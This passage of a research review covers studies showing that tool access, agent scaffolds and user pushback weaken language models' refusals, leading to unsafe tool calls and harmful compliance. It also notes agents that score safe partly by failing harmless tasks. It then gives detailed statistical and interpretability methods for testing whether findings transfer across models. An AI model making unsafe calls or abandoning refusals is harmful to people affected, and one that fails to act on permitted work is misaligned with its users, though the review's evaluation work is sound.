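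A weakened refusal signal only partly explains unsafe tool calls. Gupta and colleagues found that tool prompts weakened the signal in four of their five models, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13 to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the model then made no call.

The best-controlled comparison concerns text answers. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests with images, with and without harmless tools such as zooming. The rate at which models failed to refuse, scored by the same rule in both settings, was higher with tools in every model, by 5.7 points on average. In five proprietary models, they also varied tool access and prompt structure separately. Tools added 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 with a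 structured one, while the structure itself added at most 0.5. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image gave almost the same failure rate as a real one.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) compared fetching a web page through a tool with pasting the same text, in the same format, into the prompt. Fetching made answers more harmful in eight of nine models, by 0.05 to 0.33 on a five-point scale. Tool use therefore seems to weaken refusal, but its effect on what the model writes is small under the tightest controls. The very large gaps come from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

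### Newer models

In Takehi and colleagues' tests, the increase was only 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, also found a small gap in three Qwen3 models, which gave no unsafe answers without tools and broke safety rules in 2 to 6% of trials with them. (The two settings again had different scoring rules.)

A low rate of harmful actions is less reassuring when the agent often fails to act on harmless tasks too. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that proprietary models carried out harmful actions far less often than other models. Three of the five proprietary models had low rates partly because they didn't act, and they completed only 24 to 66% of the matching harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol's rate was 0.2% at high effort because it ran into the step limit.

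The format of the test can matter as much as the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six recent models on fixed scenarios, where the model only has to make the next decision, and in simulated runs that develop as the model acts. Harmful compliance was 0 to 7% in the fixed scenarios and 14.5 to 47% in the simulated runs. *SayDo* (2026) covers both chat and robot control. In robot control, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original hazardous instruction in 2 of 220 episodes, but gave in during 54 more when the user pushed back. Across all models, the models abandoned their initial refusals in 10% of cases in chat and 22% in robot control.

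Other tests may overstate the danger by putting the harmful request first. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, let agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before the harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B then acted safely in 58% of cases instead of 6%, and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in 92% instead of 83%. These conversations were much longer, which is further evidence against prompt length as the cause.

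The software around a model also affects whether it complies with harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested the same models in several research agents. One agent raised compliance with direct harmful requests by 70 points in one case, while another left it unchanged or slightly lower for all four models.

### Can training close the gap?

Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. In three models, tool calls for new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still called the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. So training on written refusals can carry over to actions. The other four runs were inconclusive, because the models also made fewer calls for harmless requests or produced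 broken ones, and each model had only one run.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that refusal training cannot make agents safe, because whether a transfer is harmful depends on what the user authorised, which the text may not show. This is consistent with Nawal and colleagues' result, since their requests were plainly harmful as written, but it suggests that the result won't extend to requests that are harmful only because the user lacks permission. Putting the rule in the prompt can help with such requests, as it did when the safety prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 31% to 73%.

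Developers can also train on actions directly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes some methods that combine refusals of harmful agent tasks with complete examples of harmless tool use, and others that score a model's tool choice and arguments as well as its reply.

### From a small model's refusals to an agent

A refusal in chat does carry some information about what the same model will do with tools. Gupta and colleagues' overall rates make it possible to work out how often a model made an unsafe call for requests it had *not* refused in chat, and to compare the two groups:

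| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it refused in chat. But refusal rates are a poor guide to which model is safer. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often, and Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls.

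Text-only scores predict an agent's behavior much better when its output is also text. Across Takehi and colleagues' 11 models, failure rates with and without tools correlate at 0.98. A text-only test can therefore support a claim about which models will more often refuse to *answer* harmful questions while using harmless tools, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will make forbidden tool calls.

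*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models in one family, from 3.7 billion parameters up, largely keep refusing harmful requests that are explicitly worded. On tasks where the harm lies in the action, safety depended more on the training recipe than on size, and the 32-billion-parameter model was safer than the flagship on some of them. A small model's refusals are therefore reasonable evidence that a larger model trained the same way will refuse similar requests in words.

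Even if a small model with tools breaks no safety rules, a larger one might, because the small model may be too weak to do the harm. On Kim's neutrally worded requests, Qwen3-8B broke no safety rules, but it completed only 11.5% of the harmless tasks. Qwen3-32B completed 55% of them and broke the rules in 5% of the harmful trials.

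## How to design an experiment that tests transfer

Suppose a small base model has to choose between two services that do the same job, and it picks the one listed first 68% of the time. The prompt looks like this:

```
Two services can send a message: Lark and Wren.
Request: Tell Priya that lunch is at noon.
Service used:
```

A researcher wants to know whether larger, instruction-tuned models do the same when the services are tools. This invented example is simple enough to use throughout the design, including the arithmetic.

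### State what should hold

"The preference transfers" could be a claim about direction, strength or mechanism. Direction means that other models also pick the first option more than half the time. Strength means that they pick it about as often as the small model does. Mechanism, which Trott calls function, means that the same kind of component causes the preference. If a larger model picks the first option 56% of the time, the claim about direction holds but the claim about strength fails. Writing down the claim before running the experiment fixes which results would count as transfer.

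### Cross size, training and form in one grid

The researcher takes four sizes of one model family, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All eight models get the same content in three forms: plain text, a chat message, and two tool descriptions that differ only in their names, `lark` and `wren`. This gives 4 sizes × 2 versions × 3 forms = 24 cells.

Each prompt ends just before the service name, so the outcome in every cell is the next token. The two names therefore need different first tokens, unlike `get_weather` and `get_news`. In the chat and tool cells, the base models get the same special markers as the tuned models, even though they have seen few of them in training, because leaving the markers out would change the input along with the model.

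The grid prevents the researcher from attributing an effect of tuning or format to size, but only if the analysis compares cells directly. A common mistake is to find a significant preference in the base model but not in the tuned one, and conclude that tuning removed it. *Interaction effect*, a methods article, explains that a non-significant result in one group doesn't show that the effect is absent there. The researcher has to test the difference between the groups.

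The researcher also has to choose a scale for that difference. Suppose that moving from plain text to tool descriptions raises the share of first choices from 60% to 70% in the base model and from 90% to 95% in the tuned one. The effect is twice as large in the base model when measured in percentage points (10 versus 5), but larger in the tuned model when measured in log-odds (0.75 versus 0.44). Both scales are valid, but the choice between them determines the conclusion here, so the plan should specify which one to use.

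### Check that each model can do the task

A model that ignores the request and copies the nearest name will also appear to have a position preference. To catch this, the researcher adds requests that only one of the two services can handle, and puts the right service first in half of them. A model that always picks the first option then scores 50%. The plan might count a cell only if the model scores at least 90% on these requests.

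In some cells the model will probably be unable to do the task, most likely when small base models are given tool descriptions. These cells are best labelled "not testable", because counting them as failures of transfer would treat a model that can't do the task as one that lacks the preference. If all the base models fail on tools, the grid still allows clean comparisons between base and tuned models in plain text, and among the three forms within the tuned models. But it can't show whether tuning changes the effect of tool descriptions.

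The check should drop either whole cells or the same request from every cell. If each model keeps only the requests it handles well, the models are tested on different requests, as happened with the facts task in the comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5.

### Find the mechanism again in each model

To locate what causes the preference, the researcher runs each request in both orders. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "Lark" minus the logit of "Wren". Then the pull of position, $p$, and the pull of the names themselves, $c$, are

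$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{Lark first}} - \Delta_{\text{Wren first}}\right), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{Lark first}} + \Delta_{\text{Wren first}}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is 1.0 with Lark first and −0.4 with Wren first, position contributes 0.7 and a bias towards the name "Lark" contributes 0.3. The two orders also make a good pair of prompts for activation patching. If a component carries information about the order, copying its output from one prompt's run into the other's should move the answer from one name towards the other.

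Swapping the names is better than the main alternative, adding random noise to some of the prompt's tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In a search for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. In the name task, noise made a duplicate-token head that normally helps performance appear to hurt it. They suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces. They recommend swaps instead. They also recommend scoring the results by logit difference, because a score based on probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

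Researchers have to search for the right layer again in every model. A layer number from the small model means little in a larger one, and even relative depth is unreliable, as it was for the tool-call vector. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the best layer for function vectors and task vectors varied widely between models and between tasks. A researcher who copies the layer number may look in the wrong place and wrongly conclude that the larger model lacks the mechanism.

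Searching afresh for the best settings can overstate how well a method works. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, eight strengths and up to eight group sizes of heads, or up to 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers, and kept the best result on 50 test items. Keeping the best result favours the methods, which is reasonable in a study arguing that they are brittle but would be poor evidence that they work. If all 2,048 settings had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would probably score about 74% by luck. So the researcher picks the layer and strength on one set of requests and measures the effect on another.

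Circuits also change between searches on the *same* model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automated circuit searches on GPT-2 small and on the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Each time they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

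$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The Llama circuits varied more than those of GPT-2 small, and tuning had little effect on this variation. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 redraws and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

The repeat searches also show how much overlap to expect at most between the base and tuned circuits. If two searches on the base model overlap by only 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between the base and tuned circuits is close to the best result the method could have given, though it would otherwise suggest partial transfer.

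The wording of prompts can also affect which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they compared circuits for whole datasets, which can average out such differences. It is safer to write the messaging requests in several templates and keep at least one for the final test. Otherwise, the effect of changing templates between plain text and chat could be mistaken for an effect of chat.

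### Intervene, and control for other explanations

Patching finds candidates. To show that a component or direction causes the preference, the researcher removes it and checks whether first choices fall towards 50%, then adds it to prompts where the model had no preference and checks whether they rise. A probe alone can't support the claim. Each control then tests a particular rival explanation:

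| Control | Rival explanation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any push of this size would change the choice | Steer with 19 random vectors as well as the real one |
| Request-only predictor | The probe reads the topic, not the choice | Predict the choice from the request alone |
| Length-matched text | The longer prompt causes the change | Pad the plain text to the length of the tool version |
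| Shuffled order | The model likes a name, not a position | Run every request in both orders |
| Several seeds | One training run or one split of the data got lucky | Repeat with new splits, and with other training runs where they exist |

Nineteen random vectors is a useful minimum. If the real vector were no different from them, it would rank first among the 20 only one time in 20. A single random vector is too few because the real one would rank first half the time by chance. Each random vector also has to be the same length as the real one, since adding a large enough random vector can change many choices by itself, as it did in Qwen3.5-9B.

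Researchers often report an intervention's effect as a share of the original effect, and that share becomes unstable when the original effect is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher used such a score, with 0 for a perfect circuit. It reached about 80 for one prompt, and the extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model gave both answers nearly equal logits. Some of the 24 cells will also have small logit differences between answers, so the researcher should report the raw change in logits next to the share.

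### Fix the threshold, then count the trials

The threshold should depend on how the result will be used. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking which is the smallest difference that would still support the theory or change what people do. If one of two competing tools gets 60% of the calls, it gets 50% more than its rival, which a provider would care about. This section therefore treats 10 percentage points above an even split as the smallest difference that matters. All the calculations below use the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the experiment detects a real effect of the stated size four times in five.

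To distinguish 60% from 50% in one cell takes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

independent trials. Comparing two cells takes more, because both rates are uncertain:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} + 0.842\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 388 \text{ per cell}$$

(A slightly simpler formula in Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, gives 385.)

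Showing that two cells are practically the same is a different task. In *Equivalence Tests* (2017), Lakens describes the standard method, which runs two one-sided tests. One has to reject a difference of +10 points or more, and the other a difference of −10 points or more. If both rates are really 50%, this takes

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,(0.25 + 0.25)}{0.1^2} \approx 428 \text{ per cell}$$

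The calculation uses 1.282 instead of 0.842 because both tests must succeed, so each can have only a 10% chance of missing, half of the permitted 20%. Lakens' table gives 429 after rounding up. The calculation assumes the true difference is exactly zero. If it is 3 points, the requirement rises to about 630.

Testing whether tuning changes the effect of the *form* takes even more trials, because it compares two differences and all four cells contribute uncertainty. Detecting a 10-point change near 50% takes about 785 trials per cell. If the change is similar at all four sizes in the grid, the researcher can average over them, and about 197 trials per cell are enough.

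These are all numbers of *independent* trials, and repeating a request doesn't produce independent trials. Rutterford and colleagues give the correction that medical researchers use when patients come in groups, such as clinics. With $k$ trials per request and a correlation of $\rho$ between trials of the same request, the sample shrinks by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. For 50 requests repeated eight times, with a correlation of 0.3:

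$$\frac{50 \times 8}{1 + 7 \times 0.3} = \frac{400}{3.1} \approx 129$$

So the 400 trials are equivalent to only 129 independent ones, too few even for the simplest test. Repeating the same 50 requests more times can't raise that number above 50/0.3 ≈ 167. Reaching the required 194 takes either 194 different requests answered once each or 76 requests answered eight times each, for a total of 608 trials.

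A correlation of 0.3 is a plausible guess. If requests differed so much that their chances of a first choice were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would be one third. With a correlation of 0.1, the 400 trials would carry as much information as 235 independent trials, and with 0.5, as much as 89, so it is worth estimating the correlation from a pilot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

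Miller also suggests reading the answer's probability directly, instead of repeating the request, when the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first. Setting the sampling temperature to zero is not a substitute, because the eight answers to each request would be identical and the 400 trials would provide only as much information as 50.

Since every cell uses the same requests, the researcher can also compare cells request by request. If the scores in two cells have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula it uses gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half of 1/6.)

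### Don't count significant cells

If no real preference exists in any of 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. Standard corrections for multiple testing reduce this risk. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

The opposite error, concluding that a real effect is missing from some cells, gets less attention. Suppose every cell has a true rate of 60% and 194 independent trials. Each test then has an 80% chance of reaching significance, so about 19 of the 24 will be significant. The chance that all of them are is $0.8^{24}$, about 0.5%. A researcher who expects 24 significant results will almost always report that the preference "fails to transfer" to some cells, and may then try to explain why those models are different.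 Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing one or two main comparisons beforehand and estimating them from all the relevant cells together.

### When no preference shows up

If the largest tuned model picks the first option 53% of the time, whether the preference has disappeared depends on the number of trials. One simple rule is to treat the rate as practically equivalent to 50% if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, here 40 to 60%.

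| First choices | Independent trials | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 100 | 45–61% | Undecided |
| 53% | 400 | 49–57% | No preference large enough to matter |
| 53% | 2,500 | 51–55% | A real preference, too small to matter |
| 68% | 400 | 64–72% | A preference that matters |

The first two rows would both be "not significant" in a standard significance test, but only the second is evidence that the effect is absent. Getting such evidence for a single cell whose true rate is 50% takes about 215 trials.

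This mistake is easy to make when the original finding was a null result, for instance that a small model shows no preference. If a larger model shows no significant preference either, the finding appears to have transferred, and a smaller second experiment makes this apparent success more likely. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 null results that a large cancer biology project had tried to replicate. Eleven of the 15 replications succeeded under the project's rule, which required only that both results be non-significant. Four succeeded under an equivalence test with a generous margin, and the rest were inconclusive.

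It is harder to show that a mechanism is absent, because the researcher may have missed the right component. Before concluding that the large model has no direction for position, the researcher could train a copy of it to favour the first option and check whether the search finds the cause. If it doesn't, failing to find a direction in the original model is not evidence that none exists.

### Held-out families and real conversations

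The steps so far use one model family and invented prompts. The researcher then freezes the procedure, including the templates, the rule for choosing a layer, the strength of the intervention and the threshold, and runs it once on model families that played no part in developing it. In each new model, the researcher uses the frozen rule to search for the layer again. Without held-out families, a procedure can be fitted to the quirks of one developer's models. Function vectors, for example, proved much less reliable outside the few models first used to test them.

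In the last test, the researcher takes recorded conversations in which an agent sent a message, adds an identical copy of the messaging tool to the tool list, and checks which copy the model calls. Each copy is listed first in half the cases. Choices within the same conversation are correlated, so the number of conversations matters more than the number of calls.

A real conversation is longer than the prompts in the grid's tool cells, and it includes other tools and a history of earlier calls. If the preference disappears there, the researcher can add these features to the short prompt one at a time until the result changes.

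### Seven models out of seven

Running more trials on each model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but a claim about "language models" also depends on how many models were tested, because those models are a sample too.

Suppose the preference appears in seven models out of seven. If a share $q$ of all models had it, seven random draws would all succeed with probability $q^7$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

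$$q^7 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.65$$

So a perfect record in seven models shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 65% of such models have the preference. With one failure in seven, the bound drops to 48%. Reaching 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and 95% would take 59. (The rule of three, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* describes, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n. It works well for 59 models but gives a bound of 57% for seven, which is too low.)

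Even the 65% assumes that the researcher drew the models at random and independently, which nobody does. The seven models in the study of the tool-call vector came from three developers, and five of them were Qwen models. If models from one developer always behaved alike, the result would count as only three successes in three trials, with a lower bound of 37%. The right bound is probably between 37% and 65%, but there is no good estimate of how similar related models are. One hint comes from the Pythia suite, where Trott found that the curves showing how attention to the previous token developed during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. On that measure, testing a second size of Pythia adds little information.

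The four sizes in the grid are therefore useful for studying the effect of size but a poor basis for generalizing to other families. All four tuned models probably went through much the same post-training, so the grid also estimates the effect of only one developer's tuning recipe. A researcher with a fixed budget will usually learn more about models in general from one model in each of eight families than from eight models in one family. A single family is better for learning why the preference varies.

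Naming the models tested is often more honest than generalizing to a population of models. The claim "This held in these seven models, from these three developers" doesn't assume that the models were drawn at random, and readers can judge how similar their own model is to those seven.

### Models with closed weights

Most of this research needs access to a model's internals, so production models with closed weights usually can't be sampled. A lower bound calculated from open models doesn't cover them, however many open models are tested.

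Much of the behavioural part of the experiment still works. Anyone with access to the model can present the two services as text, as a chat message and as tools, in both orders, and count the choices. If 400 different requests give a first-choice rate of 68%, that is direct evidence about the production model and doesn't depend on results from open models. It applies only to that version of the model, on that date, with those prompts. The developer may add hidden instructions or format the tool descriptions in ways an outsider can't see, so it is less certain than in the grid that the model receives the same content in each format. Developers usually don't release the base version or publish the model's size, so an outsider can't separate the effects of size and tuning.

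Researchers have to test a claim about mechanism on the closed model through the behavior it predicts. Suppose patching in the open models suggests that the preference depends on a name's rank in the list, not on how far back in the prompt it appears. Then adding neutral text between the list and the answer should leave the preference unchanged. If distance were the cause, the extra text should change it. The researcher writes down the prediction, including how large a difference still counts as "unchanged", and then tests it on the closed model.

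A correct prediction is evidence for the mechanism only if the rival explanation predicted a different result. Even then, a different mechanism could produce the same behavior, so the result shows at most that the closed model acts *as if* it had the mechanism. A wrong prediction is more informative because it shows that the account from the open models is incomplete for the closed model, although the hidden formatting could also have caused the error.

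Only the developer of a closed model can show that a particular head or direction exists in it. Outside researchers could publish the full test in advance, with its thresholds and controls, and the developer could run it and release the results whatever they are. Without such an arrangement, a developer who wants to know which tool a production model tends to choose should measure its choices directly, using the findings from open models to decide what to measure.
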